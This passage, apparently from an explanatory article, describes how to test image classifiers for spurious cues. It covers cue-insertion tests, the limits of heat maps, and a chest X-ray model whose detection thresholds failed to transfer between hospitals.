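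A suspected cue can also be tested without a map. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed their networks' faults by adding the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes, then counting how many switched to the class associated with the cue. They considered a network faulty if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did. The polar bear classifier is an unusually easy case for a heat map because the snow is visible in every bear photograph and covers a clear area. A cue such as a scanner's contrast setting could be just as damaging but would leave no bright spot on the map.

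### Checking a model before use

Maps are therefore more useful for suggesting what to test than for approving a model. According to interviews that Müller reviews, professional developers use maps to form hypotheses about which features a model relies on. Some of the developers interviewed, however, stopped looking after finding one apparent problem in a few examples. An inspector who sees a highlighted tag should add it to other images, remove it where it occurs and count how many answers change. Even if no map looks suspicious, the inspector still needs test images from other sources, such as photos of bears without snow or X-rays from another hospital. An inspector who did not build the model also needs these tests because whoever controls a model can make its maps misleading.

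In the X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the DenseNet-121 still ranked Stanford patients with fluid in the lungs above most others, with an AUC of 0.83. But with the reporting threshold chosen at the NIH, it detected only 0.8% of these cases, compared with 42.4% at the NIH. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds with labelled local cases and monitoring the model by its confidence. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the network's reported findings were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with maps most concentrated on the chest reduced it to 50.3%.
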